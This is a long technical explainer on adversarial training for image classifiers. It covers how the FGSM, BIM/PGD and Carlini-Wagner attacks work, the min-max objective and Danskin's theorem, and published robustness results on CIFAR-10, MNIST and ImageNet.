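# FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner as attacks for adversarial training

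## Adversarial training and the attack inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, chiefly neural networks, harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to make the model fail, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective ways to obtain a robust network. Several attacks can be used for this. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small steps, and is called projected gradient descent (PGD) when it starts from a random point. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model err. The choice of attack affects what the trained model can withstand and how long training takes.

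### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the model's prediction, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class.

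An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network recognises a photograph of a panda but classifies it as a gibbon with high confidence after FGSM has altered the pixels by amounts too small to see. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is a much larger change. The damage comes from the direction of the change, and an attacker who has the model's weights can compute an effective direction.

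The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The two norms permit quite different changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under an L-infinity budget of 8, the attacker may change every number by 8, which gives an L2 length of about 443. Changing a single number from 0 to 255 gives a smaller L2 length of 255, but that change is about 32 times the L-infinity budget.

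The perturbation budget also has a natural upper limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) observes that an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can be robust to such an attack.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8. After ordinary training, their larger network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 3.5% against PGD with 20 steps. After adversarial training with PGD, the same architecture had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Adversarial training therefore raised robust accuracy but lowered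 clean accuracy by about eight points, a trade-off that researchers are still trying to reduce.

A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack. The same PGD-trained network scored 56.1% against FGSM and 50.0% against seven-step PGD. Each figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the data as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

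$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\, L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

For each picture x with true label y from the data D, the inner maximisation finds the change δ, among all those the budget allows (the set S), that makes the model's loss L largest. This is the attack. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the weights θ that make the average of these worst losses over D as small as possible. In practice, an average over the training set replaces the expectation over D.

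Statisticians had studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work around 1940. When the formulation is applied to neural networks, FGSM and PGD both become attempts to solve the same inner problem, with FGSM taking a single step and PGD searching more thoroughly. Training on FGSM examples amounts to replacing the loss within the perturbation budget with a linear approximation.

Under an L-infinity budget, the model must correctly classify every point in a small box around each training image, whereas in ordinary training it only has to classify the image itself. A decision boundary that separates boxes has to be more complex than one that separates points. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn such a boundary. Under PGD training, they predicted the same class for every input, although the same networks became accurate classifiers under ordinary training.

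If the loss is small at the worst point of every box, no attack within the budget can fool the model. This guarantee depends on the true maximum, but an attack returns only one δ, where the loss may be lower. With a weak attack, training may reduce the loss at the points the attack finds but leave a much higher loss elsewhere in the box.

Another gap lies between the loss and the classification error it stands in for. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the change to an input that produces the highest cross-entropy need not cause a mistake. In a ten-class version of the paper's example, suppose one change leaves the true class with probability 0.11, a rival with 0.09 and the other eight classes with 0.10 each. The model is still right, and its loss is about 2.2. Another change gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival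 0.51. The model is then wrong, but its loss is only about 0.7, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the harmless change. The paper proposes that the attack instead maximise the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, and that only the training side use cross-entropy. Models trained this way reached robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training and avoided the late decline in robustness that standard training often suffers. The flaw is therefore real, though it seems to reduce final accuracy less than the argument alone might suggest.

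### One training step

At each step of adversarial training, the program reads a batch of labeled pictures. It holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss and how fast. The attack uses this gradient to change the pixels so that the loss increases, keeping the result within the budget. An iterative attack repeats the gradient computation and the pixel change several times. The program then holds the altered pictures fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. It discards the altered pictures and reads the next batch.

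Each attack runs against the model's current weights. Images altered once, before training, would target weights that change with the first updates. An altered image can be useful even if it doesn't fool the model. Kurakin and colleagues call whatever the attack returns a "candidate adversarial image", and the update uses it either way.

Researchers differ in how much of each batch they attack. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Kurakin and colleagues altered 16 of the 32 pictures in each batch and gave the altered ones a weight of 0.3 and the clean ones a weight of 1. They also drew a new random ε for each picture, because a network trained with a single value became robust only to that value. Mądry and colleagues altered every picture. On CIFAR-10, their attack took seven steps of size 2 from a random point in the box. They ran it only once per picture in each pass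 through the data, since the next pass would bring a new random start.

Adversarial training adds gradient evaluations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. An ordinary training step needs one gradient evaluation, while a training step with a seven-step attack needs eight, seven for the attack and one for the update.

### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

The update treats the altered pictures as fixed data, even though the worst change δ depends on the weights and shifts when they do. A full derivative of the worst-case loss would seem to need to account for that shift, which would take a lot of computation.

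Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, removes the need. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one picture and φ(θ) for its maximum over all permitted δ. Suppose that the set of permitted changes is closed and bounded, and that g is continuous and has a gradient in θ that varies continuously. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta}\, g(\theta, \delta^{*})$$

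The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at the worst input, with that input held fixed. Changing the weights also shifts the worst perturbation δ*, but because δ* maximizes the loss, a small shift in it does not change the loss to first order.

In a toy case, θ is a single number, δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 2, the worst change is δ = 1, and the gradient of the loss with respect to θ there is 1, the same as the slope of |θ|.

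Real networks break the conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, and many contain max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Both put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, so training will never land on one in practice.

The inexactness of the attack is harder to dismiss. The loss inside the box has many peaks, and PGD climbs only to a nearby one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that practitioners also generally stop the climb early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues partly address this by shrinking the box to a region where the peak PGD found is the highest, and applying the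 theorem there. This secures progress against an attacker confined to that region, but leaves open what happens in the rest of the box. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) instead proves that training still converges with an approximate maximiser, provided that the attack passes a test of how close it is to a maximum.

Mądry and colleagues also claimed too much for the case in which several changes tie for worst. They state in a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of the tied changes lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, uses the toy case to show why the claim fails. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero,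 so all of them tie. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so the update moves θ below zero and the worst-case loss, |θ|, rises. The proof of the corollary establishes that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and infers that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

In the toy case, θ is already at the minimum, so no step could have done better. With more than one weight, the fault can matter. Suppose two changes to the input tie for the highest loss and their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. A step against one gradient then raises the loss at the other change, although some direction in between may lower both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this difficulty, noting that less sensitivity to one adversarial example does not guarantee less sensitivity to the others. If the loss were convex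 in the weights, the gradient at any maximiser would at least be a valid subgradient, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

Different perturbations of the same picture often seem to produce nearly equal losses. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, it reached local maxima that were far apart within the set of allowed perturbations but had very similar losses. Cevher reports the same pattern. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre and colleagues therefore compute several adversarial examples per picture and combine their gradients into a single direction. They report that robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal values). Plain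 PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this.

The theorem motivates the update but does not fully justify it. The stronger support is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training, and the resulting networks resisted attacks they had not been trained on.

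### The usual case for iterative attacks

The recommendation to train with BIM or PGD, and to pass over both FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, rests on four premises.

1. Training needs examples close to the worst in the budget. The objective contains a maximum, and its guarantee concerns the loss at that maximum. Mądry and colleagues accordingly advise training against the strongest adversary available.

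2. One linear step does not find such examples reliably at the usual budgets. FGSM would find the exact maximum if the loss were a linear function of the pixels all the way across the box. According to this premise, the loss bends too much for that at budgets such as 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

3. A few small steps do find them. An iterative attack computes the gradient again after every step and can follow the loss as it bends. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues the loss levelled off after a small number of steps.

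4. The Carlini-Wagner attack answers a different question at a far higher price. The objective fixes the size of the change and asks for the highest loss. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and on this premise it needs many more gradient evaluations per picture to find it.

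## How FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack work

### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples for neural networks, found them by solving a separate optimisation problem for each picture with an optimiser called L-BFGS. This worked, but it was too slow to repeat at every training step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single formula:

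$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

L is again the loss, and the sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient into 1 and every negative entry into −1.

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the clean picture. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε independently of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which adds ε|gᵢ| to the sum. FGSM therefore finds the exact maximum of the linearised loss, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

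Under the L∞ norm, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a huge one, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the step that most increases the linear approximation of the loss is along the gradient g, δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM partly to test their explanation for adversarial examples. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas others had blamed extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model, many tiny changes add up. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε shifts the output by εmn if every change has the same sign as its weight. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the output shifts by about 0.96. If the signs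 are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 55 times smaller, which helps explain why random noise does so little damage.

FGSM computes one gradient, takes its signs, multiplies them by ε, adds the result to the picture and clips any value outside the valid pixel range. Its only setting is ε. Every pixel value moves by the full ε unless its gradient is zero or the clipping stops it, so the attack normally ends at a corner of the box.

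FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM digits at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. FGSM is not guaranteed to find the worst case for a deep network, because the gradient can change direction as the input changes. Wiyatno and colleagues add that a higher loss does not guarantee that the model will predict a different label.

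In the targeted form of FGSM, the attacker picks a wrong class t and subtracts ε sign(∇ₓL(x,t)) from the image, which lowers the loss for t instead of raising it for the true class. Tramèr and colleagues introduced another variant, R+FGSM, which first moves each pixel value by α in a random direction, then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α from the new point, so no pixel value changes by more than ε.

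### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM while testing whether adversarial pictures still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. The method takes a small FGSM step, computes a new gradient at the point it has reached, and repeats:

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big)\big\}$$

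The clipping works on each pixel value separately:

$$\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\}_i=\min\big\{255,\;x_i+\varepsilon,\;\max\{0,\;x_i-\varepsilon,\;x'_i\}\big\}$$

If a pixel has a value of 250 in the clean image x and ε is 8, the clipping keeps it between 242 and 255, because 258 is above the maximum pixel value. The limits are based on x rather than on the previous step, so the total change cannot exceed ε however many steps the attack takes.

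BIM has two settings besides ε: the step size α and the number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8, 20 at 16 and 36 at 32. They chose this rule of thumb to let the picture reach the edge of the box while keeping the amount of computation manageable. A pixel value needs at least ε steps of size 1 to reach the edge starting from the clean picture. At ε = 8, the two extra steps let a value move the wrong way once and still reach the edge.

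Recomputing the gradient helps where the loss is curved. For example, if changing one pixel value by δ gives a loss of 2 + 0.6δ − 0.1δ², the loss rises from 2 at δ = 0 to a peak of 2.9 at δ = 3, then falls to 0.4 at δ = 8. The gradient at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 8 moves straight to δ = 8 and lowers the loss. BIM with steps of 1 reaches δ = 3, where the gradient is zero, and stays there.

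Taking the sign at every step also keeps the attack moving where the gradient is small, since each pixel value still moves by α.

On ImageNet, raising the loss for the true class often produces uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted version, the iterative least-likely class method. It targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability on the clean image, and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that class.

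### PGD and the confusion of names

The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues uses the same update, with a projection Π in place of the clipping:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big)$$

The projection replaces any point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity box, BIM's pixel-by-pixel clipping gives the same point, so PGD differs from BIM only in its random start.

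If the loss has several peaks, BIM always climbs the same one because it starts from the clean picture. PGD starts from a random point, so it can climb a different peak on each run, and an attacker can keep the result with the highest loss from several runs. The random start also changes how far a pixel value may have to move. In CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, which move a value by at most 14, while the box is 16 wide. A value that starts less than 2 from one edge therefore cannot reach the other. BIM with the same step size gets from the centre to either edge in four steps.

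Many papers use the names BIM and PGD (projected gradient descent) interchangeably. In optimisation, projected gradient descent means taking a gradient step and then projecting the result back into the permitted set. BIM does the same, except that it uses only the sign of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD. In their report on the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues call the name PGD confusing because it already referred to the wider method and because BIM projects in the same way.

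*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documents a library of reference attacks. The library's PGD has the same settings as BIM plus a switch for the random start, and with the switch off the two attacks are identical. BIM is also called iterative FGSM, I-FGSM and iterative gradient sign. Readers therefore learn little from an attack's name in a table of results, and have to look up the starting point, the step size, and the number of steps and restarts.

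### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built their attacks to break defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image tested.

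They come in three versions, for the L2, L-infinity and L0 norms, where L0 counts the pixels that have changed. The L2 version, which is also the one in CleverHans, starts from this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

C is the class that the model predicts, t is a wrong class of the attacker's choice, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gradient descent cannot solve this directly. The predicted class jumps from one value to another, and, as *AttackBench* (2024) notes, such a constraint has no usable derivative. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the model predicts t, and add that function to the objective:

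$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the constant c sets the weight given to causing a wrong prediction relative to keeping the change small. The attack has no ε to limit the size of the change, and its only constraint is that pixel values stay valid.

### The margin loss

For f, Carlini and Wagner use a margin between logits, with Z(x′)ᵢ as the logit of class i:

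$$f(x')=\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

The difference inside the braces is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. It is positive while another class scores higher than t and reaches zero when t ties with the highest of them.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the logit of the target class t must exceed the highest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner use in their main experiments, f stops falling when the two are equal. Moving further into the wrong class doesn't lower f any more, so the distance term keeps the solution at the decision boundary. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until t's logit is 5 higher. Higher values of κ produce examples that are changed more and misclassified more confidently, and Carlini and Wagner use them to make examples that also fool other models.

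An attacker who will accept any mistake can use the untargeted form for true class y:

$$f_y(x')=\max\Big\{Z(x')_y-\max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

Carlini and Wagner define only targeted attacks. They regard an untargeted attack as a substitute that needs less computation, but is often less accurate, than running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. If κ is removed, minimising the untargeted margin is the same as maximising the quantity that Robey and colleagues propose for the attack in adversarial training.

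Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven candidates for f on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger on average than the logit margin did. Three functions based on softmax probabilities failed on roughly half the images. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although it succeeded on every image in their tests.

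Carlini and Wagner's explanation concerns c, the constant that weights the attack loss f against the distance term. On a straight line from a clean picture to an adversarial one, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the clean picture and steep near the boundary. If f uses the probability, c must be enormous before the optimiser moves at all, and that same c then overwhelms the distance term once the curve steepens. One such function needed an average c of about a million. A margin between logits changes at a steadier rate, so one value of c can work for the whole search. The argument fits functions that use probabilities directly better than it fits cross-entropy, because the logarithm in cross-entropy undoes much of the flattening.

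### The tanh variable and the search over c

BIM keeps pixel values valid by clipping after each step. Carlini and Wagner mostly use Adam, an optimiser that carries running averages of past gradients from step to step, and clipping can interfere with such methods because it moves the point after the optimiser has made its update. They instead write each pixel value as a function of a new variable w:

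$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1, and Adam can change w freely. A w of 0 gives mid-grey (0.5), a w of 1 gives 0.88, and larger values approach white. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes another software library, therefore includes a constant in its pseudocode to keep the conversion finite.

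The attack still needs a value for c. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the picture almost unchanged, with its label intact. If c is too large, reaching the wrong class outweighs keeping the change small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they could find with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

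The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a target class and a starting value of c, and convert the picture to w.
2. Run Adam on the objective for a set number of iterations.
3. If the model now predicts the target class and the change is the shortest so far, store the result.
4. Lower c after a success or raise it after a failure, and go back to step 2 until the search over c is finished.
5. Convert the best result back to pixel values and round them to whole numbers on the 0–255 scale.

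Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c when they compared loss functions, with 10,000 Adam iterations for each. This takes far more gradient evaluations than BIM's ten or twenty. Papernot and colleagues mention fixing c to save time. Adam can settle in a poor local minimum, so the original attack can start from several random points near the picture, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

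The rounding in step 5 matters more than for FGSM because some of the changes are small enough for rounding to undo. When this makes the attack fail, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again.

### The L-infinity and L0 versions

Using the L-infinity norm directly in the objective works badly. The norm depends only on the largest change, so the optimiser shrinks that change while another grows to become the largest, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ, in proportion to the excess. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer bring every change below the threshold.

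The L0 norm has no useful gradient because it counts changed pixels, and a count does not vary smoothly. The L0 version therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly, on fewer pixels each time. After each successful run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed, then fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value. When the L2 attack fails, the pixels that were free to change in the last successful run form a small set that is enough to fool the model, though not necessarily the smallest.

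### A worked example

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs, a and b, computes the score s = 3a − b and predicts +1 when s is positive and −1 when s is negative. The input is (0.2, 0.1), its true label is +1, and the loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−s)). The clean score is 0.5 and the clean loss is 0.474.

Lowering a or raising b lowers the score and so raises the loss, so the loss gradient has signs (−1, +1). With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, FGSM moves the input to (0, 0.3). The score falls to −0.3 and the loss rises to 0.854. BIM with four steps of 0.05 passes through scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 and ends at −0.3, in the same corner of the box. The gradient's signs are the same everywhere, so recomputing it doesn't help. PGD would reach that corner too, given enough steps. BIM changes the prediction at its third step but takes the fourth because the loss can still rise.

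For the Carlini-Wagner attack, treat the score as the true class's logit minus the other's, and set κ to 0. Leaving aside the limits on valid inputs, which play no part here, the objective is

$$\delta_a^2+\delta_b^2+c\,\max\{0.5+3\delta_a-\delta_b,\;0\}$$

As long as the score stays positive, the minimum is at δ = −(c/2)(3, −1), where the score is 0.5 − 5c. With c = 0.05, the attack lowers the score only to 0.25, so the prediction doesn't change. With c = 0.1, it reaches the boundary with the change (−0.15, 0.05), a score of 0 and a loss of 0.693. A larger c gives the same change, because the margin loss is flat beyond the boundary. The two classes tie at that point, so a real attack needs a slightly larger change, or a slightly positive κ, to make the prediction wrong.

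| Attack | Change to (a, b) | L-infinity size | L2 size | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| FGSM or BIM, budget 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| FGSM or BIM, budget 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.283 | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | (−0.15, 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0.3 | (−0.24, 0.08) | 0.24 | 0.253 | −0.3 | 0.854 |

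With a budget of 0.1, the Carlini-Wagner change lies outside the box because it moves a by 0.15. The lowest score in the box is 0.1, so no attack can fool the classifier there. FGSM still returns the point in the box with the highest loss, 0.644.

With a budget of 0.14, the box contains adversarial examples, because moving each input by 0.125 is enough to reach the boundary. FGSM finds one with a score of −0.06. The L2 attack still returns its change of 0.15, which is over the budget, because the nearest mistake in the L2 norm is not the nearest in the L-infinity norm. Anyone who tested the classifier with that attack alone and threw out changes above 0.14 would wrongly call the input safe.

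Raising κ does not remove the mismatch. At κ = 0.3, the Carlini-Wagner attack reaches the same score and loss as FGSM with a budget of 0.2, and its perturbation has a smaller L2 norm. But it changes a by 0.24, which is more than the FGSM budget allows.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks

FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which try to maximise the loss within a limit on the size of the change. Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-distance attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The inner maximisation of adversarial training has the fixed-budget form, so fixed-budget attacks fit it directly. *AttackBench* calls minimum-distance attacks "minimum-norm" attacks, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls fixed-budget attacks "maximum-confidence" attacks.

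A minimum-distance attack gives more information per run when testing a finished model. Suppose it finds misclassified versions of five pictures at L-infinity distances of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12. Robust accuracy against this attack is then 80% at a budget of 4, 40% at a budget of 8 and 20% at a budget of 10. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each figure. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) cite this ability to report robustness as a function of the budget as an advantage of their minimum-norm attack.

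Researchers can convert between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks to some extent. To compare FGSM and BIM with their own attacks, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which each produced the target label. Conversely, *$\sigma$-zero* (2024), which presents a minimum-norm attack for the L0 norm, compares it with fixed-budget attacks by discarding every perturbation larger than the budget. This comparison is fair when both attacks use the same norm but can be wrong when they don't, as the example with a budget of 0.14 shows.

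Some attacks combine the two approaches. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* describes one of them, an L2 attack called DDN, which looks for a misclassified input within a given radius and then reduces the radius step by step. DDN finds a small change without searching over c.

### What "CW" means in tables of results

The margin loss does not depend on the rest of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so other attacks can use it. The test that Mądry and colleagues call "CW" is PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy, and their "CW+" is the same attack with κ = 50. Both attacks stay inside the L-infinity box and do not minimise distance, search over c or use the tanh variable.

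Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps of this "CW" attack, close to the 45.8% it kept after 20 steps of ordinary PGD. This compares two loss functions within one fixed-budget attack, and does not show how the network would fare against the original Carlini-Wagner search. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large a change it needed, so their attack could reach its reported 100% success rate even on a network that resists every change within a small budget.

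## How strong each attack is and what it costs

When researchers call an attack strong, they may mean that it reaches a high loss within the budget, causes errors on a large share of images at that budget, or finds errors very close to the clean image. Adversarial training needs the first kind of strength, most tables of results report the second as a success rate, and Carlini and Wagner reported the third as a distance.

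Which attack is strongest can depend on the measure. Suppose that, with a budget of 8, attack A raises the cross-entropy of three pictures to 5, 5 and 0.5, while attack B raises all three to 1.2. A has the higher average loss, 3.5 against 1.2. But a loss of 0.5 leaves the true class with a probability of 0.61, so the third picture is still classified correctly under A. A loss of 1.2 leaves the true class with a probability of 0.30, so another class can be more probable. If that happens on all three pictures, B has a success rate of 100% and A has one of 67%. Attack C, which finds errors at distances of 3, 4 and 9, also succeeds on 67% of the pictures at a budget of 8. At a budget of 4, it still succeeds on two of them, while A and B may succeed on none.

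### The loss reached within the budget

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, and found similar final losses with no outliers. The angle between any two of the resulting changes to an image was close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" found that PGD runs from many random starting points ended at similar loss values. The paper therefore conjectures that an attack using only gradients will not find a much higher loss than PGD does. It does not rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient methods rarely reach.

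### The success rate at a fixed budget

The attacks differ most clearly on undefended networks. Kurakin and colleagues ran three of the attacks on four undefended ImageNet classifiers, three versions of Inception v3 and one Inception v4, with an L-infinity budget of 16 out of 255. Top-1 error is the share of pictures whose highest-ranked class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share whose true class is not among the five highest-ranked.

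| Attack | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 40–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 70–76% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 99–100% | 94–97% |

FGSM's measured top-1 error was between 63% and 69% across perturbation budgets from 2 to 32. The network misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images, so FGSM adds a little over 40 points. In many of the cases where FGSM succeeds, the true class is still among the network's top five predictions. BIM pushes the true class out of the top five more often, so its top-5 error is almost as high as its top-1 error.

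BIM and the least-likely-class attack take the same number of steps of the same size, so their results differ because of their objectives. BIM moves the picture away from the true class, while the least-likely-class attack moves it towards one particular wrong class. The latter's 99% figure therefore reflects a well-chosen target as well as iteration, and it overstates the advantage of plain BIM over FGSM, which is around ten points here.

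Kurakin and colleagues also ran the least-likely-class attack in a single step. Comparing this with the iterative version is a cleaner test of iteration because both attacks have the same target. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network under attack.

| Budget | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

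Every increase in the budget makes the attack more damaging when it takes several steps, but the one-step attack stops improving at a budget of 4 and is slightly weaker at 16 than at 8. A larger budget still allows every change that a smaller one does, so the decline must come from the method. The single step always uses the full budget and follows the gradient at the clean image, and at 16 it overshoots changes that would have worked.

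Adversarial training narrows the differences in strength between attacks. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM, 20-step PGD and PGD with the margin loss stayed between 45.8% and 56.1%. Their results on a PGD-trained MNIST network, which they attacked with perturbations of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, show in more detail how attack strength changes with extra computation.

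| Attack on the MNIST network | Gradient evaluations per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

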